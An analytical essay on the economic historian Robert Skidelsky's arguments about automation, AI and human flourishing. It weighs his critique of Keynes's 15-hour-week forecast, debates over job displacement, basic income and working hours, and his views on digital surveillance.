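# Robert Skidelsky's warning about AI, automation and human flourishing

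## Skidelsky, Keynes's forecast of a 15-hour week, and the argument of "The Machine Age"

Robert Skidelsky (1939–2026) was a British economic historian, best known as the biographer of the economist John Maynard Keynes. In his last years he warned that machines, above all artificial intelligence (AI), threaten people's work, freedom and survival. He made this case most fully in *The Machine Age* (2023), which Other Press published in the United States as *Mindless* (2024). In an interview that The Jordan Times ran as *Keynes, AI and the future of work* (2024), he summed up the book and named three risks: AI makes a growing share of workers redundant, it gives governments and businesses far better means of spying on people, and its uncontrolled advance could end in human extinction, in part by worsening dangers such as nuclear proliferation and global warming.

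Skidelsky came to the University of Warwick in 1978 as Professor of International Studies, became Professor of Political Economy in 1990 and retired in 2006, according to the university's *Reflections on the life and work of Emeritus Professor Lord Skidelsky* (2026). His three-volume biography of Keynes, published between 1983 and 2000, won five prizes. From 1991 he sat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament. The House's tribute *Never afraid to speak or to change his mind* (2026) calls him "something of a nomad", who left Labour in 1981 to help found the Social Democratic Party. He later joined the Conservatives and ended on the cross benches, with peers who belong to no party. From 2003 to 2024 he wrote a monthly column for Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers around the world. He died on 15 April 2026, aged 86.

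### Keynes's forecast and its three mistakes

The book grew out of a short essay by Keynes, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). The Great Depression had just begun, and Keynes thought people were drawing the wrong lesson from it. Compound interest and technical invention had raised living standards in Europe and the United States about fourfold since the start of the modern age, and he saw no reason for them to stop. He calculated that if capital grew by 2 per cent a year, the world's stock would be seven and a half times as large after a century. He predicted that by about 2030 the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high as in 1930.

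Keynes expected some workers to suffer along the way from "technological unemployment", which occurs when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He regarded this as a passing phase. In the long run, it meant that humanity was solving its economic problem, the struggle for subsistence, and that three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week would be enough. People would then face the harder question of how to use their free time well.

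Skidelsky found that average real income per head in rich countries had risen from about $5,000 to $25,000 (in 1990 dollars), much as Keynes expected, but that the average full-time week had fallen only from about 50 hours to 40. He concluded that Keynes had got three things wrong. Keynes ignored the difference between needs and wants, and so missed insatiability, the tendency of wants to grow without limit. He treated work purely as a burden, which economists call a "disutility", when it is also a condition of a meaningful life. And he ignored distribution, assuming that everyone would share in the gains.

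Two of these charges are too strong. Keynes did separate "absolute" needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from "relative" needs, which they feel only because satisfying them puts them above their neighbours. He granted that relative needs may be insatiable, but he was wrong to suppose that people who had satisfied their absolute needs would mostly turn to other things. He also doubted that they would be happy with nothing to do. He feared a general "nervous breakdown", thought that the rich of his day had mostly failed at leisure, and wrote that for ages to come everybody would need some work to be contented. The charge about distribution holds up better. Keynes wanted people to share the remaining work as widely as possible, but he didn't explain how the income from machines would reach those who did not own them.

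By 2024 Skidelsky had dropped the second charge, at least against Keynes personally. He told the Jordan Times that Keynes knew work was more than a cost, and he blamed the Industrial Revolution for merging two once-separate ideas of work. He credited the distinction to the ancient Greeks, though he used Latin words for it. *Negotium* is work people do because they need to earn a living, and *otium* is self-realisation through work. A joiner who fits kitchens for wages all week and builds a boat on Sundays does both. On this view, a machine that takes over *negotium* could be a blessing, provided that the joiner still has an income and can keep building the boat.

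Anjalika Bardalai (2024), in a review of *The Machine Age* for the Society of Professional Economists, wondered whether the economists might be right after all. If many jobs are getting worse, as Skidelsky argued, more people will come to see work as only a cost. The distinction still holds, since a bad job is simply *negotium*, but one of the reasons for fearing automation becomes weaker. The worse a job has become, the less meaning its holder loses with it, and the remaining loss is mainly of pay, status and company. Skidelsky could consistently hold that work gives life meaning and that machines degrade work, but his complaint would then be narrower, about the loss of good work rather than of work in general.

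### What the figures on hours imply

Skidelsky's own figures can be used to check his verdict that Keynes was right about income and wrong about hours. Income per head equals output per hour, times hours per worker, times the share of people who work. If that share has not changed, output per hour must have risen by the growth in income divided by the change in hours.

| | Income per head (1930 = 1) | Weekly hours | Output per hour (1930 = 1) |
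|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| What happened | 5 | 40 | 5 ÷ 0.8 = 6.25 |
| Keynes, low end | 4 | 15 | 4 ÷ 0.3 = 13.3 |
| Keynes, high end | 8 | 15 | 8 ÷ 0.3 = 26.7 |

An hour of work came to yield about six times as much as in 1930, but it would have had to yield 13 to 27 times as much for Keynes to be right about both income and hours. Income reached the level he forecast on schedule only because hours fell much less than he had expected. Had people in rich countries cut their week to 15 hours at the productivity they actually reached, their income would have been about 1.9 times the 1930 level, or some $9,400, which is less than half the lowest figure Keynes had in mind.

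A fourfold rise in income would have required a 32-hour week. Insatiable wants, the pleasures of work and the unequal division of the gains may explain why people work 40 hours instead of 32. They cannot explain the other 17 hours of the gap between 40 and 15, unless one thinks that people should have settled for much less than Keynes promised. If the share of people in work has risen, output per hour has grown by less than 6.25 times and the shortfall is larger. Longer holidays, which Skidelsky mentioned elsewhere and which weekly figures leave out, have the opposite effect. Neither adjustment is likely to double the figure.

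Someone could still defend the fifteen-hour week by arguing that twice the income of 1930 is enough. Skidelsky does not go that far in his preface, but he had thought for years about how much would be enough.

### "How Much Is Enough?"

Skidelsky wrote *How Much Is Enough?* (2012) with his son Edward, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, and the two explained it in a joint Carnegie Council talk, *How Much is Enough?* (2012). They argued that needs have a natural limit but wants do not. Past a certain point, people want things because others have them, or because others don't, so no quantity of goods can satisfy them. This insatiability exists in every society, but in their view only capitalism freed the desire for goods from moral and customary restraints and made that desire a measure of progress.

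The Skidelskys doubted that people work long hours because they love their jobs or dread idleness, since workers had campaigned for shorter hours for two centuries. They found inequality and insecurity more plausible causes. Robert Skidelsky pointed out that hours stopped falling in the 1980s, just when inequality began to rise, and that most people earn less than the average and so have yet to reach the plenty that might persuade them to work less. The Skidelskys also blamed advertising for inflaming wants. Winton Bates (2012), in *Is it the duty of government to realize the good life for all citizens?*, replied that advertisers were just as busy in the 1950s and 1960s, when hours were falling. Advertising may well keep wants alive, but it is a poor explanation of why hours stopped falling when they did.

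"Enough", for the authors, means enough for a good life, and they gave that phrase a definite content. They looked for goods that all cultures recognise, that people value for their own sake, that do not reduce to some other good, and that people cannot do without if they are to live well. They arrived at seven:

- health, the body in good working order over a reasonable span of life;
- security, a justified expectation that life will go on much as before, without war, revolution or economic upheaval;
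- respect, having others treat one's views and interests as worth considering;
- personality, the ability to form and carry out a plan of life of one's own;
- harmony with nature;
- friendship, including family ties and every other relationship of affection and trust;
- leisure, which means activity done for its own sake, and is therefore close to *otium* and a long way from rest.

More output does not automatically bring any of these, and pursuing it can damage several. An economy that keeps moving capital and restructuring firms gives people less security and makes lasting friendships harder to form. Gross domestic product, the usual measure of growth, counts only what passes through markets. The Skidelskys objected to growth as a permanent goal, though Edward Skidelsky told the Carnegie Council audience that it is sometimes vital. They chose not to base their case on the exhaustion of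 natural resources, because new technology might postpone it, and the moral argument would then fail along with the factual one.

Critics objected most to paternalism. The authors wanted a basic income, shorter hours, a progressive tax on consumption and curbs on advertising, and they called these measures "non-coercive" because they rely on incentives. Bates, who shared much of their picture of the good life, replied that people who reject it must still pay the tax. Mises Wire's *On the Skids*, a libertarian review, cites John Stuart Mill's argument that people gain more by letting one another live as they see fit. On this view, a state could be neutral simply by leaving people's spending alone.

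Mises Wire quotes the Skidelskys' answer from the book. They wrote that their commitment to personality and respect rules out coercion, but that no political system can avoid bias, and it is better to be honest paternalists than "backdoor" ones. In LSE's *Five minutes with Robert Skidelsky* (2013), Robert added that powerful forces always shape preferences, so the choice is between one influence and another. He could also cite precedent, as governments have limited working hours since the nineteenth-century factory acts.

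Bates is right that "non-coercive" is too strong a word, since nobody can opt out of a tax. The appeal to neutrality is weaker, because existing taxes are not neutral either. An income tax, for example, falls on paid work and spares leisure. The proposals also differ a good deal in how much pressure they put on people. Jan Ott of Erasmus University Rotterdam, in *Good Question, Nice Answer, but Why Without Happiness?*, thought that any such list of goods is somewhat arbitrary and can easily lead to paternalism, but found that a basic income would leave individuals freer than before to stay out of the rat race. Ott proposed adding people's own happiness to the list. The Skidelskys had refused to do so because people can be happy for bad reasons, like a student on a double dose of Prozac who no longer minds failing his exams. Their position therefore requires someone to judge other people's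 lives from outside, and they never resolved that part of the objection.

### From organising work to organising society

In 2012 Skidelsky wrote about money and time. By 2023 he thought Keynes had missed two further things. Keynes assumed that once machines freed people from work they would be free, and overlooked how machines could be used to control the rest of their lives. Keynes also assumed "no important wars", though he made his forecast only twelve years after the end of a world war. *The Machine Age* begins with the story of the mechanisation of work and adds two more, one about freedom and one about survival.

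In 1829 the essayist Thomas Carlyle announced an "age of machinery", and Skidelsky took its four elements from him. The first was a "mechanical philosophy", the habit of seeing the world as a machine, and then of seeing people as machines for producing value, whose behaviour follows laws that science can discover. The second was new industrial arts, in which scientific knowledge replaced the tinkering of craftsmen. The third was the division of labour, which split the making of a pot or a pin into small tasks for different workers. The fourth was impersonal bureaucracy, which meant obedience to rules without regard for persons. Skidelsky saw its modern form in computer systems whose decisions seem beyond appeal because they seem scientific.

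Skidelsky defined technology as the application of the mechanical philosophy, first to the organisation of work and then to the organisation of life. The book's main claim concerns this move from work to life. An engineer can say what would make a factory more efficient because the factory has a product, but a society has no agreed product. Skidelsky argued that reformers who try to "optimise" society confuse process with purpose, because an arrangement ideal for rulers may be very bad for everyone else. Older rulers wanted obedience and accepted human nature as it was, but from the eighteenth century on, reformers hoped to perfect it and to build societies in which faults could not arise. His chief example was Soviet communism, and he thought that information technology had made such control possible on a large scale.

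The clearest example of the link is the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor. His "scientific management" shaped work in Henry Ford's factories, but he believed that the same principles would settle social conflicts in general, and Lenin admired him for it. Historically, however, the mechanising of work and the mechanising of society look more like parts of one ambition than the successive stages that Skidelsky's formula suggests. Jeremy Bentham designed his Panopticon, a prison in which one unseen governor watches every cell, in 1786, more than forty years before Carlyle's essay, and he already had schools and hospitals in mind.

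Each story pairs a promise with a threat. Chapters 1 to 7 are about work and include the Luddites' resistance to new machinery. People hope for freedom from necessity but may end up useless. Chapters 8 to 13 are about society and run from Plato through the Enlightenment to the dystopian novels of the twentieth century. The hope here is freedom from dogma, and the danger is dictatorship by algorithm. The last four chapters are about computers and AI, where the hope is to escape natural disaster and the risk is extinction.

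Skidelsky also sketched five possible futures. In the most cheerful, machines take over drudgery and free the mind for higher things, as Keynes had hoped. The second is also optimistic, but Marxists think it requires the end of capitalism, and technological utopians think it requires building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly every domain, with morals better than our own. The third is spiritual extinction, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where drugs and conditioning keep people content and take away their freedom. The fourth is apocalypse, which could come because technology runs out of control, as in *Frankenstein*, or because it breaks down and leaves people helpless, as in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops". In the fifth, people recover a world of choice through religion and simple things, perhaps along non-Western lines. Here Skidelsky drew on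 Fyodor Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, whose narrator asks how anyone can know that human beings need reforming.

Skidelsky was pessimistic. He thought people could either seek technical remedies for the dangers that technology creates or depend less on machines. Technical remedies, he thought, might save fragments of human life but would destroy what gives it value. Depending less on machines made sense to him, but it required a way of thinking that included both religion and science, and he found it "inconceivable" that this would return widely enough and soon enough to matter.

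Reviewers questioned whether the book's method could support its broad argument. The historian David Edgerton, in *Human Says No*, called it a book about books, not machines, and complained that most of the works it discusses are not about machines either. Mark O'Connell (2023), in *The techno-optimist fallacy*, praised the pages on Taylor and on capitalism, but found long plot summaries of famous novels, a second-hand summary of the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's work, and no clear view of the "idea" promised in the subtitle. Andrei Rogobete, in CEME's *'The Machine Age' by Robert Skidelsky*, was more favourable, valuing the book as a warning and as a counterweight to Silicon Valley's "techno-hype". But Rogobete also found it more a history of ideas about machines than a history of technology, and objected that it gives too little credit to markets and to the improvements in working conditions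 that technology has brought.

O'Connell's last point seems overstated. The idea appears in the introduction, through Carlyle's mechanical philosophy and its spread from the workshop to the state, even if the reader then loses sight of it for chapters at a time. Skidelsky conceded much of the rest in advance. He called the book "over-ambitious" and admitted that he had treated several specialised literatures only superficially, but argued that the relation between humans and machines had become the most urgent problem of the age and was, in the old sense, a philosophical one. That is a fair defence of the range of his reading. It gives less support to his predictions, because Huxley and Dostoevsky can show what people have feared from machines and why, but not how many workers a machine will displace.

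## Will machines take the work, and who gains if they do?

Most economists have long given a reassuring answer to the question of how many workers machines will displace. In *The AI Road to Serfdom?* (2019), a Project Syndicate column, Skidelsky set out that answer fairly before attacking it.

### The compensation argument

He compared people who fear machines to novice chess players, who see the first move and miss the ones that follow. They see that power looms put weavers out of work. But the looms also make cloth cheaper, so people can buy more of it and still have money left for things they could not afford before. Employers hire workers to produce those things, and the new jobs make up for those lost. This is the compensation argument, and Skidelsky accepted that events had supported it since the Industrial Revolution. By his figures, an hour of work in rich countries produced 25 times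 as much as in 1831, and people worked fewer hours for higher incomes.

When prices fall, wages buy more, so workers gain without needing a union, a minimum wage or a redistributive tax. Skidelsky linked this point to the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that prices should fall wherever technology advances. The argument holds only if competition for work does not push money wages down.

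The proviso matters a lot to the weavers. Suppose looms cut the price of cloth by 40 per cent, and households spend a tenth of their money on cloth. The cost of living falls by 4 per cent, so anyone whose pay has not changed is about 4 per cent better off. But a weaver who has to take another job at four-fifths of the old wage is about 17 per cent worse off, even with cheaper cloth.

The novice asks what happens when automation reaches every industry. The economist replies that machines will complement people instead of replacing them, much as a human with a good computer could still beat the best computer at chess. Workers will need "upskilling", or retraining for tasks machines cannot yet do, and people will still do the work that depends on personal contact, dexterity or unusual decisions. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, forecast that automation would eliminate routine jobs in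 the middle of the skill range, while demand for highly skilled work would rise and low-skilled work would stay much as it was. The economists Maarten Goos and Alan Manning called the jobs that remain "lovely" and "lousy".

Autor has since become more hopeful. AEI's *The end of work* reports that he now argues AI can expand the middle of the labour market by spreading expertise, so that nurses do more diagnosis and paralegals draft complex filings.

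### Skidelsky's replies

Skidelsky's first reply was that automation no longer stays in one industry. A weaver could once move to a trade that machines had not reached, but software is entering offices, shops and hospitals at the same time. This argument is weaker than it looks, because if goods get cheaper everywhere, people have more to spend everywhere, and steam and electricity also spread across the whole economy. Skidelsky must also show that people will have no advantage in the work this extra spending creates, a premise he added only later.

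Skidelsky argued in *Death to machines?* (2014) that automation could push wages down. If a machine does for $5 an hour what a worker does for $10, employers will keep switching to machines until workers accept $5, and wages will fall further as machines improve. He took the worry from the early nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo, who first welcomed machinery but then added a chapter to his *Principles* conceding that it could "render the population redundant". Skidelsky admitted that this had not happened in the industrial age, because cheaper goods raised real wages and workers could usually do things that machines could not. He thought workers were now losing that advantage, since computers had moved into services and the share of wages in national income had been falling for thirty years. In 2019 he added that people with middling skills would join the competition for lousy jobs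 while they retrained.

Transitions also take a long time. In *How to Prevent an AI Apocalypse* (2023), Skidelsky counted 250,000 handloom jobs lost in Britain between 1820 and 1860. The economist Nassau Senior had advised the weavers to "get out of that branch of production", and eventually they did, but a weaver who was twenty when the decline began was sixty when it ended. Over the same years, the country's population and income per head grew rapidly. Skidelsky is therefore right about the harm to the weavers, even though the economists are right that the country as a whole gained. Horses had only their muscle to offer, and Skidelsky noted that they did worse, since their numbers fell sharply once trains and motor vehicles arrived.

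Skidelsky expected AI to spread faster than the loom had. In a December 2017 column, which Social Europe ran as *Racing The Machine*, he discussed an estimate by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, that 400 to 800 million people would need new occupations by 2030. McKinsey wanted training on the scale of the Marshall Plan and opposed any attempt to slow automation. Skidelsky saw a dilemma, because a technology that arrives faster destroys more jobs but also brings its benefits sooner.

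Skidelsky doubted that retraining would solve the problem, because machines keep improving while people study. In 2019 he asked how many generations would have to be sacrificed before workers caught up. Chess has since come to support his argument, as a human adviser now adds little or nothing to the best programs. In another column, quoted by the Progressive Economy Forum, he also argued that the problem was too little demand for labour, not a surplus of the wrong kind. If there are fewer jobs than people, retraining only improves a worker's chances of getting a job ahead of someone else.

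Skidelsky supplied the missing premise in *Humans and Machines* (2025), an essay he assembled from recent talks. In the past, he wrote, people whose work was automated moved to jobs that machines could not yet do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual tasks people can, could take those new jobs too.

Econlib's *AI, Technology, and Work* (2026) answers that human desires are unlimited, so people will always find new jobs satisfying them. Skidelsky agreed that desires are unlimited, but blamed them for keeping people at work. Machines could also do the work of satisfying those desires, so unlimited desires don't guarantee jobs for people. A better answer relies on comparative advantage. Even if AGI does everything better than people, computing power is limited, so it makes economic sense to leave people the tasks at which the machine's lead is smallest.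 That would preserve jobs but not wages, because no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same task, as with the $5 wage of 2014. AGI therefore threatens wages more surely than jobs, and much depends on who owns the machines.

### Power, distribution and the purpose of work

Skidelsky thought mainstream economists said too little about who decides how automation affects workers. In his 2019 report, *How to achieve shorter working hours*, he borrowed an example from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. An invention lets the workers in a pin factory make twice as many pins, but the world needs no more pins. With the same machine, the workers could all work four hours instead of eight for the same pay, or the owner could sack half of them. Skidelsky argued that employers choose how fast to automate and hence how much leisure workers get, so describing workers as "choosing"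 between time and money exaggerates their freedom.

He made the same complaint about distribution, saying that McKinsey wanted wages to follow productivity but ignored how recent gains had gone overwhelmingly to a small minority. He also accused its researchers of confusing "more efficient", a technical claim, with "better", a moral one. The first charge is unfair to economists in general, since Autor's forecast is almost entirely about distribution. The second is fairer, because even when a model shows that a change raises output, someone still has to ask whether people want to live with the result.

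His emphasis changed over the years. In 2014 he wrote mainly about wages, and said that less need for labour ought to be hopeful news, but that society had no way to turn redundancy into leisure. He thought the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811–12, were wrong on many points but deserved more than a footnote. More than a hundred of them were hanged or transported to Australia. In December 2019 he complained in *Economic possibilities for ourselves* that writing about robots "rarely transcends the world of work".

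*Work in the Future* (2020), which Skidelsky edited with Nan Craig, widened the discussion by including historians and anthropologists as well as economists. Rachel Kay's chapter on automation and working time in Britain traces the long dispute over working hours to the factory, which moved manufacturing out of the home and let employers set the terms. In 2023 Skidelsky proposed "neo-Luddism" as a useful addition to public debate, and in 2025 he applied the word to himself. By then he thought technology had reached diminishing returns, and he feared its military uses more than the loss of jobs.

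### Is new work still appearing?

In the 2019 report, Skidelsky wrote that the new wave of automation had so far produced few economic benefits or woes. Six years later, he repeated a claim that AI could replace up to eight million British workers within ten years. He gave no source, but the number matches *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* (2024), published by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank. IPPR's researchers assessed whether AI could help a person do each of 22,000 tasks 50 per cent faster. They judged that 11 per cent of the tasks were exposed to existing tools, and that 59 per cent would be if companies connected AI to their other software. They outlined three scenarios for this deeper integration.

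| Scenario | Jobs lost | Gain in GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Full displacement | 7.9 million | none |
| Central | 4.4 million | 6.3% |
| Full augmentation | none | 13% |

Skidelsky quoted the worst of the three scenarios, and the ten-year deadline does not come from IPPR's announcement. The British government called the research "hugely speculative", according to Fortune's *AI apocalypse could wipe out 8 million jobs in the U.K* (2024). More seriously, the scenarios assume the answer to the question at issue. We can know that AI makes a person faster without knowing whether the employer will keep that person. In the first row, every exposed job disappears and the economy gains nothing, which excludes the compensation argument by assumption.

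Even the worst case requires less dramatic technological progress than it seems to. About 34 million people work in Britain. If eight million of them lost their jobs over a decade and the remaining workers produced as much as all 34 million had, output per worker would have to grow by about 2.7 per cent a year. According to Skidelsky's own report, British productivity grew by 3.1 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973, when unemployment was mostly below 2 per cent. Productivity growth at that pace does not destroy employment if demand keeps up and people can do the new work.

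Evidence that new work still replaces lost jobs is mixed. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites research by Autor and colleagues finding that displacement has intensified over four decades while new work has not always kept pace. It also cites Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found early signs that AI is hitting entry-level workers hardest. Companies laid off more than 100,000 technology workers in 2025 and named AI as a main reason in over half the cases. That share may be too high, because firms that hired too many people have a reason to blame AI instead.

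On the other side, the American economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, saw little effect on employment outside a few narrow sectors as of October 2026. He also offers a useful test, which is that productivity must rise sharply if far fewer people produce the same goods. In *The GOP Wants to Put Workers Under AI's Thumb*, he pointed out that the Congressional Budget Office expects growth of only 1.5 per cent a year over the next decade. However, the test may register the change late. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that several clerical occupations make little use of AI today despite high potential exposure.

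Employers' forecasts are of little help. *Don't Panic* (2026), a sceptical brief from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes two World Economic Forum reports. The 2023 report projected a net loss of 14 million jobs to automation by 2027, and a later survey predicted that AI and related technology would create 11 million jobs and replace 9 million. The forecast changed from a net loss to a net gain, though the two reports do not measure quite the same thing.

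The finding about entry-level workers also gives some reason to doubt Autor's optimism. Early studies of coding and customer support suggest that AI helps beginners most. But a tool that brings beginners up to the level of experienced workers may also make those workers productive enough to manage without them.

AI's capabilities have changed much faster than employment has. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent.

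The index covers only work that people can deliver over the internet, which excludes nursing and plumbing, and it measures completed projects rather than lost jobs. It supports Skidelsky's points about the speed of change and the difficulty of upskilling. It also weakens the inference from past automation, because earlier machines did not become able to do the new jobs while people were moving into them. Employment data do not yet support a number close to his figure of eight million.

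### Shorter hours, basic income and wealth taxes

Skidelsky wrote in 2025 that for the story to end happily, people would have to slow the destruction of jobs, think harder about replacing them, provide incomes for those whose work had shrunk, and pay for it with "swingeing wealth taxes". He had worked out some of this in detail in 2019.

In 2018 John McDonnell, then Labour's shadow chancellor, asked Skidelsky to look into legal limits on working hours. With Kay's help, Skidelsky found that full-time employees in Britain worked 42.5 hours a week, more than anywhere else in the European Union except Greece and Austria. He recommended that the state guarantee a job, at no less than the national living wage, to anyone who could not find one. He also wanted the state to invest in public services, introduce a 35-hour week there within ten years without loss of pay, and use its purchasing power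 to improve hours and conditions among private contractors. In poorly unionised industries, he proposed forums of employers, unions and government. Listed companies would have to forecast how new machinery would affect jobs and hours. He also called for stronger individual rights, including an end to Britain's opt-out from the EU's 48-hour limit.

Skidelsky called a national cap on working hours "not realistic or even desirable", because industries differ and exceptions had weakened the French 35-hour law. Yet he also wanted to change working norms to prepare for "hour-capping legislation". The two statements are consistent only if he meant caps that vary by industry and are introduced after habits have changed.

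Labour went further later that month, when McDonnell promised an average full-time week of 32 hours across the economy within a decade, with no loss of pay. Leeds University Business School's *Four-day work week is a necessary part of human progress* explains that McDonnell meant to revive collective bargaining and set up a Working Time Commission that could recommend longer statutory leave. Skidelsky had proposed forums because he thought a general return to the old industry-wide bargaining with unions was unfeasible. Labour lost the election that December.

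Skidelsky had already argued in *Basic Income Revisited* (2016) for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Its purposes were to relieve poverty and to reject work as the point of life. He wanted the payment to start small and grow with the productivity of capital, so that everyone would share in the profits of automation. In a 2024 interview with Project Syndicate, reprinted by The Jordan Times, he argued more bluntly for taxing the wealthy and regarding everyone as having a right to the "unearned" income that only rentiers now enjoy. He kept the principle but left out the link to productivity, which was the more interesting idea.

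Skidelsky changed his mind more seriously about idleness. In 2016 he called it "morally obtuse" to argue that an income without a job must demoralise people, and pointed to the industrious rentiers of the nineteenth century. In 2025 he listed joblessness, even with compensation, as a curse to resist. Both views may be true, because losing a job is different from never having needed one. If so, money alone will not make up for what a sacked worker has lost.

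Skidelsky's remedies are also in tension with one another. In 2019 he wrote that payment for work should replace payment for non-work, which is the opposite of a basic income, though a government could still offer a modest income for all and a job for anyone who wants one. His views on the pace of automation are harder to reconcile. In the 2019 report he called for more automation, especially of public administration, because he thought shorter hours required higher productivity. By 2025 he wanted to slow job destruction, though he did not say how, and doing so would also shrink the gains he hoped to tax.

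In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker then spends less, and other firms bear most of that loss. Skidelsky had credited the most thoughtful Luddites with much the same insight, that lowering incomes destroys businesses.

In an example with seven firms, a task costs £100 when a worker does it and £30 when a machine does. Displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost pay, and they spend half of any income on the firms' products. Automating a task therefore saves the firm £70, but it also cuts the worker's income by £70 and spending on the firms' products by £35. The firm that automates bears only £5 of that lost spending. Each further task is harder to automate, and with the paper's illustrative costs the firms stop at 65 per cent of tasks. If they acted together, they would stop at 35 per cent and all earn more. A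 tax of £30 per automated task, equal to the loss to the other six firms, brings the rate down to 35 per cent.

A basic income leaves it at 65, because a firm's sales then rise by the same amount whether or not it automates. A tax on profits also fails, because it takes a share of whatever the firm earns and does not change which choice earns most. Retraining helps in part. If displaced workers recovered 60 per cent of their pay, the gap between how much firms automate and the level that would suit them all would shrink from 30 points to about 17, mainly because automation would do less harm rather than because firms would automate less.

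Skidelsky wanted a basic income to share the gains, never to restrain firms, so none of this refutes him on that point. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also warn against reading their result as a verdict on every basic-income scheme. Their model takes as given the share of lost pay that workers recover, so it doesn't settle whether new work will appear. If workers recovered more than they had lost, firms would automate too little and the right policy would be a subsidy.

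Baker prefers to shorten working hours. Americans work about 1,800 hours a year, and Baker argues that if AI raised productivity by a third, the country could keep everyone employed and produce as much as before on 1,200 hours each. That would actually take a rise of a half. A rise of a third would allow a cut to about 1,350 hours, which helps the argument because Germans already work close to that. Congress could move toward shorter hours by making employers pay the overtime premium after 34 or 36 hours a week instead of 40, and Baker thinks this would be an easier political fight than a basic income.

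But yearly pay holds steady in this example only if hourly pay also rises by a third, which would give workers the whole gain. Baker does not expect the market to bring that about. *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom* (Baker, 2026) credits the shared prosperity of the post-war decades chiefly to unions, to which about a third of American private-sector workers then belonged. Skidelsky's report made a similar point about Britain, where the large cuts in hours came when unions were strong.

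The economist Alex Tabarrok has remarked that 40 per cent unemployment and a three-day week are the same thing, which is true of total hours worked. Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (2026) pairs that remark with the magazine's own reporting that AI had cut some eight-hour jobs to as little as two hours, and that companies were not giving workers the saved time back. Russell's pin factory example left out this possibility, in which everyone keeps working eight hours and the owner sells more pins.

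## Surveillance, lost skills and dependence on machines

Skidelsky thought machines would also harm people who keep their jobs and live in comfort. His argument about them begins with a prison.

### A prison people enter for convenience

In Bentham's Panopticon, an unseen governor watches a ring of cells from a central tower. Because the prisoners never know whether he is looking, they must behave as though he always is, so the prison hardly needs guards. Skidelsky saw the one-way flow of information as the key to the design. He thought that tracking devices and face and voice recognition software had reproduced this arrangement without the tower.

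In the preface to the paperback, Skidelsky wrote that people enter the digital prison voluntarily, because it promises freedom from outside coercion, and that they supply information about themselves by using devices for convenience. Once inside, they find it hard to leave. In *Can We Avoid a Franken-Future with AI?*, a late 2024 interview from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, he said that one click to approve something is enough to trap you.

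Elsewhere, he was less sure that people have a choice. In *Age Against the Machine* (2023), he wrote that tracking systems take us in "willingly or not", because we depend on computers for shopping and banking. This is the better version of the argument. When most customers bank by phone, the bank closes its branches, and the remaining customers have to do the same. People who choose convenience remove the alternative for others, so even those who never wanted to join find it hard to leave.

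The comparison with Bentham has another weakness. The Panopticon works only if prisoners know that someone may be watching, yet the American preface, on the Other Press site, describes people entering "oblivious to its snares". People who don't know about the watcher have no reason to police themselves. Companies mostly rely instead on recording what people do, predicting what they will do next and adjusting what they are shown. Skidelsky described both methods in 2023, when he imagined a "Big Seller" anticipating every desire and a Big Brother stopping every mischief, but he treated them as a single system. A seller gains nothing by frightening customers, whereas a government that wants obedience may prefer people to know it is watching.

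### The state or the companies?

The scholar Shoshana Zuboff calls the sellers' business "surveillance capitalism", an economic order that treats human experience as free raw material for prediction and sales. Skidelsky drew on her work approvingly in *Creeping Toward Dystopia* (2023), a column he published six months before the book. He repeated her point that American security agencies nurtured the companies' technology after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to use it themselves, and he gave the data-analytics firm Palantir as an example.

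In the book he was more critical. O'Connell quotes him calling the state "a much more powerful and sinister agent of surveillance than capitalist platforms", and harder to break up or regulate. He thought that Zuboff, like other left-wing critics, saw capitalism as the enemy and the state as merely its agent. *Letter in the Guardian on AI 2nd of August 2024* gives the best reason for his view. Politics needs a private sphere in which people can think without fear of arrest, and a company cannot arrest anyone. The disagreement matters in practice because Zuboff looks to law to restrain the companies. If Skidelsky was right, her approach relies on the state to control companies that are less dangerous than it is.

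The book summarises Zuboff's ideas second-hand, as O'Connell complained, and dismisses them in a few lines as Marxist. The complaint is fair, because the book passes over the real disagreement between Skidelsky and Zuboff. Zuboff, writing in New Labor Forum, describes the economic system as the puppet master and technology as the puppet, so the same devices could serve other ends under other rules. Skidelsky thought that technology was itself inhuman, whoever owned it. Soviet surveillance, which had no advertising motive, partly supports him. But he wrote in his own column that how far governments spy depends on political checks as well as on technology, and he contrasted China with the European Union, whose AI Act forbids "social scoring" but makes exceptions for national security.

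Skidelsky seems never to have replied to his reviewers in print, but he did soften the claim. In *Will Artificial Intelligence replace us?* (2024), he called the argument over whether business or the state is the worse watcher largely "a sham battle", because the two use the same technology and usually cooperate. A year later he was worrying about the state again, writing of an "Orwellian creep" after Parliament banned the group Palestine Action under terrorism law and police held his daughter-in-law's 75-year-old mother overnight for joining a protest. The episode shows why the power to arrest matters so much, but the police did not need digital surveillance to use it.

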